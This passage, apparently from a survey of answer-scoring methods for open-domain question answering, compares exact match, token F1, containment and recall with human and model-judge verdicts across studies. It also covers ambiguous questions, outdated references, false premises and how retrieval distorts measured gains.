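| Comparison | Capture rates (%) | Largest reversed lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues, SQuAD, 3 systems | 86–93 | None |
| Min and colleagues, 8 trained systems | 76–85 | 1.4 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues, 10 trained systems | 69–78 | 2.0 |
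| Kamalloo and colleagues, all 12 systems | 18–78 | 39.2 |
| *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Natural Questions | 72–92 | 8.5 |
| *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, TriviaQA | 95–100 | None |
| Badshah and Sajjad, Natural Questions | 42–58 | 4.6 |
| Badshah and Sajjad, TriviaQA | 71–82 | 3.0 |
| Badshah and Sajjad, HotpotQA | 53–67 | None |

Low capture rates alone do little harm to rankings. On HotpotQA, containment missed a third or more of every model's correct answers and still ranked the models correctly. Large leads reverse when one system's capture rate is far below another's, as InstructGPT's was. A model may also word its answers differently when it receives documents, which would distort comparisons between its scores with and without retrieval in the same way.

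Badshah and Sajjad's result on FreshQA, which includes many questions about recent events, does not fit the pattern. Human graders reversed the string-score order of five of the ten model pairs, although all the models had the same prompt. They ranked Mixtral first, at 86.0%, and the small Mistral 7B ahead of Llama and GPT-3.5. These human scores are surprising, since small models without search should do poorly on recent events, and may reflect a problem with the grading rather than with string matching.

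### Newer models

Models can word their answers differently even when given the same prompt. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked eight open-weight models to reason step by step and answer from supplied passages. On about 1,100 HotpotQA questions, Mixtral had an exact match score of 7.1% and the smaller Qwen 2 7B had 41.2%. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge, they scored 84.6% and 82.4%. Mixtral was also slightly ahead under a second judge, but five points behind under a third. By any of the three judges, most of the 34-point gap in exact match came from wording. On DROP, a benchmark that asks for numbers and dates, Mixtral scored 0.1% on exact match and 60.6% when judged by a model.

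Ho and colleagues also labelled 1,288 answers by hand. Across individual answers, the average correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the Qwen judge. The exact match figure may be too low, because the labelled answers probably included unusually few exact matches. Llama 3.1 70B had none among its labelled answers, yet it had 61% on the 1,051 questions the study took from one of its four datasets.

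Correlations across whole systems can look much better. *CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about local knowledge, compared systems' averages and found correlations above 0.85 between word-overlap scores and human judgments of correctness. It attributes this to the many names among its answers, which leave less room for rewording. A correlation that high mainly means that weak systems score low and strong ones high, so word-overlap scores can still put systems with similar scores in the wrong order.

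The most recent comparisons are between versions of the same model. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested whether a cue helps models recall facts they had failed to produce. Exact match was lower than a judge's score because it counts correct answers with extra words as wrong, but the cue improved exact match for every model, by 9.5 to 25.6 points. The cue does seem to help, but the size of the gain is less certain because a cue that gives the start of an answer may also bring its wording closer to the reference.

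*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) compared training methods for the small model Llama 3.2 3B on 35,821 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. It first counted an answer as correct if the answer contained the reference or the reference contained the answer, then rescored everything with ordinary containment match. The leading method stayed ahead, and its lead over the closest rival method grew from 5.4 to 6.3 points. A shift of almost a point, even between two versions of one model, matters little when the lead is five points, but it could change which of two closer methods ranks higher.

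## What the scores do with redundant and false content

A candidate answer can add unnecessary or false information to the reference answer. Dado and colleagues fault exact match and token F1 for not fully accounting for either. Exact match gives 0 in both cases, token F1 penalizes both equally, and containment match and token recall penalize neither.

### What extra words cost

A candidate of p words that contains the whole reference answer of g words has a token F1 of 2g / (p + g), so a 20-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 2/21, or 0.10. The first extra word lowers the score the most, from 1 to 0.67, while the twentieth lowers it by less than 0.005. A 20-word answer that contains a five-word reference scores 0.40, so answers of the same length lose more on questions with shorter references.

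Token F1 does not depend on what the extra words in an answer mean. Adding ten words to a correct one-word answer lowers its score to 0.17, whether those words are useful, irrelevant or false. A short wrong answer can therefore match or beat a correct sentence. When the question is where One Direction are from and the reference answer is "London, England", the wrong answer "Manchester, England" scores 0.5 because it shares a word with the reference. The correct reply "One Direction are from London, England" also scores 0.5, and any longer correct reply scores less.

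Containment and token recall ignore extra words, even on questions that ask for a list. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) notes that on these questions containment becomes a kind of recall that gives credit only if the system returns every correct item. A system that returns fifty titles, including all five correct ones, scores as well as one that returns only those five.

### Five answers to one question

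*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, by Adlakha and colleagues, uses the question "What is the capital of Canada?" to distinguish an answer from its supplementary details. The table shows the scores of five possible answers against the reference "Ottawa".

| Candidate answer | Words after normalisation | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment | Token recall |
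|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada and lies in the province of Ontario | 11 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada and lies in the province of Quebec | 11 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| Toronto, Montreal or Ottawa | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

A careful reader would rate the first three answers highest and about equally, since all are correct and they differ only in how much they add. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) likewise treats an exact answer and an equivalent one as about equally good. It calls a correct answer with a false or unsupported claim attached "overinclusive-invalid", and says incomplete answers should generally score above those that introduce false information.

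The order of the last two answers is debatable. The Quebec answer names the right city but misleads anyone who relies on the province. The list contains nothing false, but the asker has to choose among three cities. The Quebec answer is more useful to someone who only wanted the capital, so the list probably belongs last. Token F1 ranks the list second, ahead of the correct sentence.

F1 rewards a system for listing its guesses. If a system has n equally likely answers of the same length, with no words in common, naming one of them has an expected score of 1/n. Naming all of them, separated only by commas, always scores 2/(n + 1), which is higher whenever n is more than 1. With two possible cities, for example, the list scores 0.67, while a single guess averages 0.5. Containment gives the list full marks however long it is, while exact match gives it 0, which is right for a question with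 one answer.

### How the scores compare with people's verdicts

Adlakha and colleagues measured how these weaknesses affect real answers. They gave four language models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) retrieved passages and questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA, whose questions come from conversations. From each dataset they took 100 questions for which the retrieved passages included the one containing the answer, giving 1,200 answers in total. Two graduate students judged whether each answer was accurate and gave the asker the information they needed. They agreed 92% of the time, and a third student settled the disagreements.

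The students accepted 961 answers and rejected 239. The table gives the average score for each group, with GPT-4 as a model judge for comparison.

| Score | Average on correct answers | Average on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Token recall | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Exact match accepted only 22% of the correct answers, but it also accepted only one of the 239 wrong ones. *CLEV* (2025) similarly found that it accepted at most 0.7% of wrong answers on any task. A high exact match score is therefore good evidence that a system answers correctly, but a system may score low only because it answers in full sentences.

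Of the 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less, about 61% scored low because they were more elaborate than the reference. One HotpotQA question asks at which theatre the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist. Alpaca replied with a full sentence naming the composer, the Ars Nova Theater and its city, which scores 0.26. Such sentences were a much smaller share of exact match's misses in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, where most systems had learned to give short answers, whereas these four models received no examples of the expected format.

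Token recall doesn't penalise elaboration, and it correlated with human verdicts better than the other string scores did. Its rank correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.60, compared with 0.53 for containment, 0.47 for F1 and 0.27 for exact match. Recall also did better than BEM, the small classifier trained on human ratings (0.54), but worse than GPT-4 (0.67).

Because of these correlations, Adlakha and colleagues used recall to compare the models with FiD, a smaller system trained for each benchmark. These are the results on Natural Questions.

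| System | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | Token recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 8.8 | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

Llama-2 is last on exact match and F1 but first on recall. The first two scores clearly understate its accuracy, but recall may overstate it, because a longer answer has more chances to include the reference's words. People did not judge the full set of answers, so Llama-2's five-point lead over FiD in recall could be partly due to longer answers.

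### Hedges, lists and rejected answers

An answer can also contain the reference answer without committing to it. Under SimpleQA's three-grade scheme, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), hedging does not change whether an answer is graded correct or incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) adds that an answer listing several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted. The table applies these rules to three replies about Canada's capital.

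| Reply | Token F1 | Containment | Grade under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Ottawa | 0.67 | 1 | Correct |
| Toronto, Montreal or Ottawa | 0.40 | 1 | Not attempted |
| Toronto, not Ottawa | 0.50 | 1 | Incorrect |

The flatly wrong reply gets full marks under containment and a higher F1 than "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". Other graders have similar rules. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) applies SimpleQA's rule on hedging to Natural Questions, and the grading form in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) has a separate label for answers that offer several candidates without choosing one. The grader compares an answer with the reference only if the answer commits to a single candidate.

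How often containment credits such replies depends heavily on how a study prompts its models. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) told models to give short answers, then checked 200 containment scores by hand and found them all correct. The models wrote only the name of a person or place, and wrong answers usually named a different one. A sample of 200 can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, but errors were clearly uncommon. Badshah and Sajjad found similarly few wrongly accepted answers.

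In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found far more scoring errors in conversations where the user supplied the correct answer. Tran's matcher accepts a reply if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, so it credits "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the reference is "Edward Hopper". The small open-weight model Mistral-7B often wrote long replies of this kind, so Tran used a language model to check whether each full reply endorsed the correct answer. On 200 TriviaQA questions, the matcher counted 49 of Mistral's wrong answers as corrected after the user stated the right one, but only 39 still counted after the check.

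The gap was larger on 139 questions where Mistral had stuck with a wrong answer when asked again. The table shows the share of its next replies that counted as correct.

| What the next message contained | By the matcher | By a language model reading the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, stated plainly | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| The correct answer, presented as a retrieved note | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| A retrieved sentence containing the answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |

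In the second row, most of the replies that the matcher accepted did not adopt the correct answer. People can tell fairly reliably whether a reply adopts it. Two people separately labelled 300 replies from the study and agreed on 253 of the 272 that both found clear.

These rates are probably much higher than on an ordinary benchmark, because the message had just given the model the correct answer. A language model also produced the corrected figures, and a separate model judge in the same study failed the accuracy test Tran had set in advance. Unlike Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 mostly copied the supplied answer word for word, though Tran checked other models' replies only by searching for negating words. Containment may therefore overstate one model's accuracy much more than another's in the same experiment.

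A model can also get false credit for its reasoning text. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in models that handle images and text, warns that containment scores rise when a model mentions the reference answer while reasoning, whatever it concludes. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) counts only complete words and phrases. This prevents matches inside longer words, but a reference answer that the model mentions and then rejects still counts, because it is also a complete word or phrase.

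Li and colleagues limit the problem by scoring only the first sentence of each reply. They explain that containment can otherwise reward models for copying passages or listing candidates. The cut removes most padding but can also remove the answer. One model's reply to a question about a phishing test began by mentioning "a discrepancy regarding the specific date of the incident", and a grader who sees only that sentence can't credit an answer that comes later. For their own benchmark, they also instruct the model judge to accept extra context only if the answer clearly commits to the correct value. A correct value mentioned only incidentally, beside a wrong main answer, doesn't count.

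### Checking the extra words against the documents

Adlakha and colleagues judge correctness only on the part of an answer that responds to the question. They propose checking the rest with K-Precision, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the supplied passage. Like Ragas's faithfulness score, K-Precision penalises true details that the model adds from memory. An older measure, K-F1, also penalises answers that leave out parts of the passage, which makes little sense when a good answer may use only one line of it.

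The test of K-Precision used answers that the same four models wrote from passages known to contain the answer. People labelled each answer as fully, partially or not at all supported. Removing cases where the passage turned out not to be relevant left 544 answers, 85% of them fully supported. K-Precision had a rank correlation of 0.50 with these labels, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4 as the judge and 0.24 for GPT-3.5. K-F1 had a correlation of −0.10, so it tended to give slightly lower scores to better-supported answers.

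A correlation of 0.50 is only moderate, and the two answers that place Ottawa in a province show why. Suppose the passage reads "Ottawa is the capital of Canada. It lies in the province of Ontario and faces Gatineau, Quebec, across the river." Both answers use only words from the passage, so both have a K-Precision of 1. If the passage didn't mention Quebec, the false answer would still score 10/11, or 0.91, because only one of its words would be missing. A faithful paraphrase that used several words not in the passage would score lower. Checking answers claim by claim avoids this problem but takes more work.

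Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge that both proposed measures, token recall and K-Precision, are easy to game. Token recall may give a statement and its negation the same score, although the researchers expect models to affirm more often than they deny. A system that copies everything in the prompt gets perfect K-Precision, and also perfect recall if the prompt contains the answer, so using the two measures together doesn't stop a system from copying.

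As a safeguard, a third test gives the model a related but irrelevant passage, and the model should reply "I don't know". A system that always copies from the passage fails this test, and one that always declines fails when the passage contains the answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 declined 98% of the time when given an irrelevant passage, but also 47% of the time when given the right one. Leaving out any of the three measures would hide a serious fault in some systems.

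### Whether redundancy is a fault

Adlakha and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which users preferred verbose answers, and they describe wordiness as a useful trait that builds trust. If so, token F1 penalises something that many people want. A full-sentence answer can also confirm how the system interpreted the question. Someone who asks about Georgia and reads that "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia" learns that the system interpreted "Georgia" as the country.

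SimpleQA's grading rules allow extra detail. Its instructions, reprinted in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), include a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. They count as correct an answer that gives the daughters' full names, the names they commonly use and their dates of birth. That answer's token F1 against the reference "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama" is 0.22.

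Other graders treat unrequested content as an error. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) presents a benchmark whose reference answers are lists of points scattered across many documents. One question is which regulations and financial support apply to a new cheese-making business in Vermont. The judge, GPT-4o, accepts an answer only if it includes every reference point and nothing irrelevant to the question. The paper also reports a softer score, a version of recall, which requires only that every reference point is present.

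| Model | Complete, with nothing extra (%) | Complete (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.2 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.1 | 49.0 |
| DBRX | 15.7 | 35.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks eighth of the 15 models tested on the strict score, which counts extra content as an error, and fifth on the softer score, which doesn't. GPT-4o mini leads it by 14 points on the strict score and by less than two on the softer one. The way a score treats redundancy can therefore change a comparison between models, even when a model judge grades answers by meaning.

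The extra points may not all be faults. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some reference answers omit relevant information from the documents, so a model can lose credit for including it. They think this affects recall less. They also adapted K-Precision for the judge by asking it whether the documents discuss every point in an answer. The documents did so for 78% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers but only 53% of DBRX's, which suggests that DBRX added more material of its own.

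Whether true extra content helps therefore depends on the asker and the amount. A date of birth takes a few seconds to read, while a page of background can make the answer hard to find, and someone using a voice assistant can't skim. Bulian and colleagues allow for this by objecting only to "excessive" superfluous information, and Voorhees by giving each listed fact a length allowance. But no asker benefits from a false addition, and it can do more harm when readers trust full explanations more. A score could reasonably ignore moderate length and still penalise falsehood, but a count of shared words can't, because it gives the Ontario and Quebec answers the same score.

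## Whether matching the reference means the asker's question was answered

Even a perfect comparison with the reference answer shows only that a candidate agrees with what an annotator wrote. In Natural Questions, the annotator had to work out from a short query what someone else wanted to know. If the annotator guessed wrong, or the facts have changed since, an answer that is useless to the asker can match the reference, and the answer they wanted can score 0.

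### Questions with several readings

Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may want the date of the London premiere, 4 November 2001, or the date it opened in cinemas, 16 November. *AmbigQA* (2020), which includes a similar example, found that over half of the questions in the open version of Natural Questions are ambiguous. Crowd workers searched for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions, then reworded the question for each answer so that no other answer fit. Other workers checked the results. Many of the questions look clear to people who don't know the subject, as the Harry Potter question does to anyone unaware of the premiere.

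*AmbigQA* also changes the scoring. A system has to return all the plausible answers, each with its own rewritten question. If it returns m answers, the key has n, and c of them match, then precision is c/m, recall is c/n, and

F1 = 2c / (m + n).

This is the formula for token F1, with whole answers in place of words. A system that gives only the cinema release date for the Harry Potter question scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67, and one that gives both dates scores 1.

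A stricter version weights each matching answer by a score for its rewritten question. This score compares the words the system added to or removed from the original question with the edits in the key. Suppose the key adds "in cinemas" and the system adds "in US cinemas". Two of the system's three added words are right and none is missing, so the edit scores 0.8, and the score for the single date falls from 0.67 to 0.53.

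A system can also ask the user what they meant. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarification question and the possible answers. Exact match gives a clarification question a score of 0, though it may be the best reply in a conversation, since the user then gets one relevant answer instead of a list.

### Raters who disagree about the question

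Human graders don't solve the problem, because they also have to guess what the asker meant. Min and colleagues give an example from the EfficientQA competition, the question "who has the most superbowl rings", which could be about a team, a player, or any person, including coaches. All three raters recognised the ambiguity, but they split three ways on "Pittsburgh Steelers", the right answer if the question is about teams. Two rated "Tom Brady" definitely correct and none rated it incorrect, although two coaches had more rings.

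Across the competition, pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct (Cohen's kappa 0.71), but only 61.3% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous (kappa 0.23). The number of questions judged ambiguous in a benchmark therefore depends heavily on who looks for them and how hard. *AmbigQA*'s workers were searching for alternative readings, so its figure of over half probably includes many questions that most people would understand the same way.

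Raters can also understand a question without knowing what form of answer the asker wants. One competition question was when Naruto, the hero of an animated series, finds out about Jiraiya's death. The reference answer is an episode title, "Somber News", and a system answered with the date the episode aired. A fan who wants to watch the scene would probably prefer the title, but "when" suggests a date.

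### Answers that depend on the date and place

The correct answer to many questions depends on when or where the person is asking. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimated that this is true of roughly 16.5% of the questions in the open version of Natural Questions. They had crowd workers write a short timeline for each time-dependent question, with the current answer, the previous one and the period when each was true. Each test question comes with a date or place, and exact match compares the system's answer with the one for that date or place.

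| Question | Date or place | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the most three-point shots in the NBA? | 2005 | Reggie Miller |
| | 2014 | Ray Allen |
| When was the last time states were created? | United States | 1959 |
| | Nigeria | 1 October 1996 |

Zhang and Choi used their timelines to test whether a retrieval system gives current answers when it has newer documents. With a copy of Wikipedia from February 2021, the system DPR correctly answered 26.6% of questions whose answers had stayed the same since 2018, but only 11.5% of those whose answers had changed. An answer key from 2018 would hide this weakness because it would count the old answers as correct.

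Stating the date doesn't remove the faults of exact match. Zhang and Choi themselves answered 100 dated questions and 100 questions tied to a place, and scored only 57% on the first set and 34% on the second. Often the question was still ambiguous or their answer had a different form from the reference, such as "5 July 1945" for "July 5, 1945".

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many reference answers are out of date. A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change, and a search program looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

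| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions examined | 7,830 | 11,313 |
| Questions whose answers can change (%) | 10.19 | 2.22 |
| Outdated references among those (%) | 24.19 | 37.05 |
| Outdated references among all questions (%) | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The figures of 24% and 37% apply only to the questions whose answers can change. The corresponding shares of the whole benchmarks are small. They are also somewhat uncertain, because about 10% of the search results in a hand-checked sample were wrong.

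Outdated references still lower some models' scores more than others'. On the changeable Natural Questions items, the share of answers that were current but disagreed with the key ranged from 9.5% for Llama 3.2 3B to 24.1% for GPT-4o mini. Across the whole benchmark, these models would lose about 1.0 and 2.5 points respectively. The figure for GPT-4o mini is probably too high, because it would mean that the model gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated reference, although it gave the current answer to only 37% of changeable questions overall. But even a one-point difference could decide a close comparison, and it would favour the model with the older knowledge.

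Benchmark makers can keep reference answers from going out of date by putting dates into the questions. *ListQA*, for example, asks which branches of a café chain opened from 2000 to 2024 instead of which branches exist. An audit of 481 of its questions found errors in only 1.7%, mostly because of ambiguous wording. But people seldom put such dates in their own questions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) instead attaches a reference date to each verdict in its benchmark of Japanese claims. The date makes clear when the verdict was true, but someone still has to update the evidence and verdicts to keep the benchmark current.

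### How much detail the asker needs

If the reference answer for when the US flag got its 50th star is "July 4, 1960", the answer "1960" has an exact match of 0 and a token F1 of 0.5. The year is enough for someone wondering how old the current flag is, but not for someone planning an anniversary. How specific a location should be also depends on the asker. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as the location of the Citrus Bowl, an American football game, but a person booking a flight needs the city and a person already in Orlando needs the stadium.

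Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, propose a method called GRANOLA QA, which lists correct answers from the most specific to the least. For where the actress Fiona Lewis was born, the list is "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". A candidate matches a level if its token F1 with an answer at that level is above a threshold, so this is still string matching with a longer key. The method gives two scores:

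- Accuracy is 1 if the candidate matches any level, and 0 otherwise.
- Informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the most specific level that the candidate matches, and 0 if it matches none. The benchmark's maker chooses λ. With λ = 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" earns 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37.

Yona and colleagues added these levels to 12,452 questions from EntityQuestions, a benchmark whose questions, like PopQA's, were generated from Wikidata. A language model wrote the coarser answers from short Wikidata descriptions. When Google's PaLM 2-L answered in the ordinary way, accepting answers at any level raised its accuracy from 49.5% to 55.1%. The rise is small because the model usually gave a specific answer even when it was wrong.

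Accepting every level of detail raised accuracy much more, by nearly 20 points, when the models matched the detail in their answers to their knowledge. To do this, Yona and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what they had in common. For the birth date of Mark Bils, ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. These answers share only the year, which is correct. Ordinary scoring would count most of these coarser answers as wrong, although the year may be all the asker needs.

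Comparing answers by general similarity of meaning doesn't fix this. On BLEURT, a trained measure of text similarity, PaLM 2-L's correct but coarser answers averaged 0.28 against the specific reference, and its wrong answers averaged 0.26.

But accepting coarse answers can also give credit to answers that are barely informative. For the question of who wrote *The Adding Machine*, the answer levels are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright", and most askers would learn nothing from the last. Yona and colleagues also note that coarse answers are easier to guess, since a model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Informativeness reduces the credit for such answers, but it uses the same λ for every asker.

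### Questions with a false premise

Some questions have no correct answer of the kind they ask for. The title of *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) is an example. A helpful reply would correct the premise, since Thomas Edison, the person usually credited with the lightbulb, was not a linguist. If a benchmark included this question with "Thomas Edison" as its reference answer, exact match would give full credit to that name and none to a reply that corrected the premise.

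| Reply | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Edison | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No linguist invented it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No linguist did; the lightbulb is usually credited to Thomas Edison | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The reply that gets full marks on every metric could leave the asker believing that Edison was a linguist. The short correction scores 0 on every metric, and the longer one passes containment only because it mentions Edison.

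Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found false presuppositions in 25% of the questions they took from online forums where people seek information. Forum users often ask about things that puzzle them, so the share may be lower among search queries. It's probably lower still in the open version of Natural Questions, which keeps only questions for which an annotator found a short answer. If so, the benchmark seldom penalises a system for correcting a false presupposition, but it also hardly tests whether a system can do so. Yu and colleagues found that existing systems adapted to the task could identify presuppositions moderately well but struggled to tell whether they were true.

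### Right answers without the right evidence

A system can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Many HotpotQA questions ask for a fact about someone the system must first identify from another article, but the system may guess the fact without identifying the person. On a yes-or-no question, a guess has about an even chance of being right. An asker who receives a correct guess has no good reason to trust it.

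Yang and colleagues address this in HotpotQA with a joint F1 score. They multiply the answer's precision by the precision of the supporting sentences, do the same for recall, and compute F1 from the two products. Suppose a question needs two sentences, and a system answers correctly but names only one of them. Joint precision is 1 × 1, joint recall is 1 × 0.5, and joint F1 is 0.67. If the system names two wrong sentences, joint F1 is 0 even when the answer is correct. Joint exact match is stricter and requires both the answer and the set of sentences to be exactly right.

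The results for the first two systems in the table below come from *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019), and those for the other three come from *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020). The last column is joint exact match divided by answer exact match.

| System | Answer exact match (%) | Joint exact match (%) | Matching answers with exactly the right sentences (%) |
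|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' baseline | 44.44 | 11.56 | 26 |
| QFE | 53.70 | 35.40 | 66 |
| Qi-2019 | 49.48 | 22.28 | 45 |
| Select & Forget | 46.09 | 22.78 | 49 |
| Regularised model | 49.67 | 14.56 | 29 |

Qi-2019 and the regularised model are almost tied on answers, and Select & Forget is behind both. On joint exact match, which also counts the supporting sentences, Qi-2019 is nearly eight points ahead of the regularised model, and Select & Forget is half a point ahead of Qi-2019.

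Scoring only the answers can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. *Compiled Memory* (2026) rewrote GPT-4o's instructions using lessons from earlier HotpotQA attempts. The first version drew lessons only about reaching the answer. It raised answer F1 but lowered supporting-sentence F1, so the next version drew lessons about both.

The joint score measures whether a system can identify the right supporting sentences, but not whether it used them to answer. One part of a system could pick the sentences while another gets the answer elsewhere. Some HotpotQA answers come from article titles, which are never marked as support in the benchmark. The test can't be applied in its usual form to a closed-book model, which has no numbered sentences to choose from.

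### What fixed references make possible

The best defence of fixed references is that nobody can score an answer without deciding what counts as correct. The people who typed the queries in Natural Questions are anonymous, so no grader can ask them what they meant. Even researchers who study ambiguity need reference answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguous questions from clear questions with many valid answers, and it leaves the clear ones out when it scores response quality because no finite list could cover their answers. EfficientQA included such a question, which asked for a city in the American Midwest. The reference was "Des Moines" and a system answered "Kansas City".

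A flawed answer key may also do little harm to comparisons between systems that all give short, direct answers. The EfficientQA systems all answered this way, and their ranking stayed almost the same when Min and colleagues kept only the unambiguous questions. But a system that corrects false premises or asks what the user meant would lose points that its competitors keep.

Trivia questions avoid many of these problems because their writers design them to have one answer, often adding clues until only one fits. This may help explain why so few TriviaQA answers can change with time. However, we learn less from these questions about askers who can't supply such clues.

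Min and colleagues tried to bring some of this precision to search queries used in a contest between people and computers. They left out questions that depended on the date or were too ambiguous, and a human judge researched every answer. The judge could accept "to pass away" as the meaning of crossing the rainbow bridge, although the only reference answer was "heaven". Even so, one remaining question was who said "I'll make mincemeat out of you". The human team reasonably thought this meant who first used the phrase, but the reference answer was Klondike Kat, a cartoon character known for saying it.

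## Whether string scores measure the gain from retrieval correctly

Retrieved documents can change a model's wording as well as its accuracy, and both affect string scores. Comparing the same model with and without retrieval therefore doesn't rule out the reversals that occur when systems word their answers differently.

### How wording enters the gain

Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Let s be the capture rate, the share of those correct answers that the score accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The average score is then

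score = a·s + (1 − a)·f.

The formula also holds for token F1 and token recall if s and f stand for the average scores of correct and wrong answers.

If retrieved documents don't change s or f, the score rises by (s − f) times the gain in accuracy, so the measured gain is too small but has the same sign as the true one. In the answers that Adlakha and colleagues had people grade, s − f was 0.22 for exact match, 0.35 for token F1 and 0.62 for token recall. A true gain of five points would therefore appear as 1.1 points in exact match, 1.75 in token F1 and 3.1 in token recall.

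A change in s, the share of correct answers that the metric accepts, distorts the measured gain more. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly from memory, mostly in full sentences, and exact match accepts 30% of those correct answers. With retrieved documents, the model answers 65% correctly and copies short phrases, so exact match accepts 70% of its correct answers. Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, so f, the share of wrong answers accepted, is about 0.

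| | Closed-book | With documents | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 65% | 5 |
| Capture rate | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| Exact match | 18% | 45.5% | 27.5 |

When f is 0, the gain in the score splits exactly into two parts:

gain in score = (average s) × (change in a) + (average a) × (change in s).

In the example, accuracy contributes 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 points, and wording contributes 0.625 × 40, or 25 points, ten times as much.

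Retrieval could plausibly raise s this way, because a model that searches Wikipedia can copy names in the form that the annotators of Natural Questions and HotpotQA saw there.

Documents can also lower the capture rate, s, by leading a model to explain its answer, cite a source or mention a complication. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% while the capture rate falls from 70% to 50%, exact match drops from 42% to 37.5%. Retrieval then looks harmful even though the model is right more often. At that lower capture rate, accuracy would have to reach 84% to keep exact match at 42%.

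Containment match tolerates longer answers, so retrieval should change s (the share of correct answers it accepts) less, but it can still change f (the share of wrong answers it accepts). A model that copies whole sentences from a passage may include the reference answer without giving it as the answer. If accuracy (a) stays at 60% and s at 90% while f rises from 2% to 10%, the containment score rises from 54.8% to 58.0%.

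Exact match can greatly overstate the gain from retrieval. Kamalloo and colleagues compared FiD-KD, which retrieves Wikipedia passages, with InstructGPT, which answered without retrieval. FiD-KD led zero-shot InstructGPT by 38.2 points on exact match, but by only 1.7 points when people judged the answers. When InstructGPT had 64 example questions in its prompt, FiD-KD led by 16.9 points on exact match but trailed by 2.7 under human judgment. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two are different models and FiD-KD had also trained on the benchmark's questions.

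### Studies that scored the same answers both ways

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of documents lengthening answers. The study used 1,900 questions about invented events, which no model could have learned about in training. Four small models received one to five documents, each enough for GPT-4o to answer the question. In one condition, the extra documents were copies of the first. In another, they were different texts about the same event, such as a news report and a blog post. A model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, graded the answers.

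| Model | One document | Five copies of it | Five different documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 80.1% |

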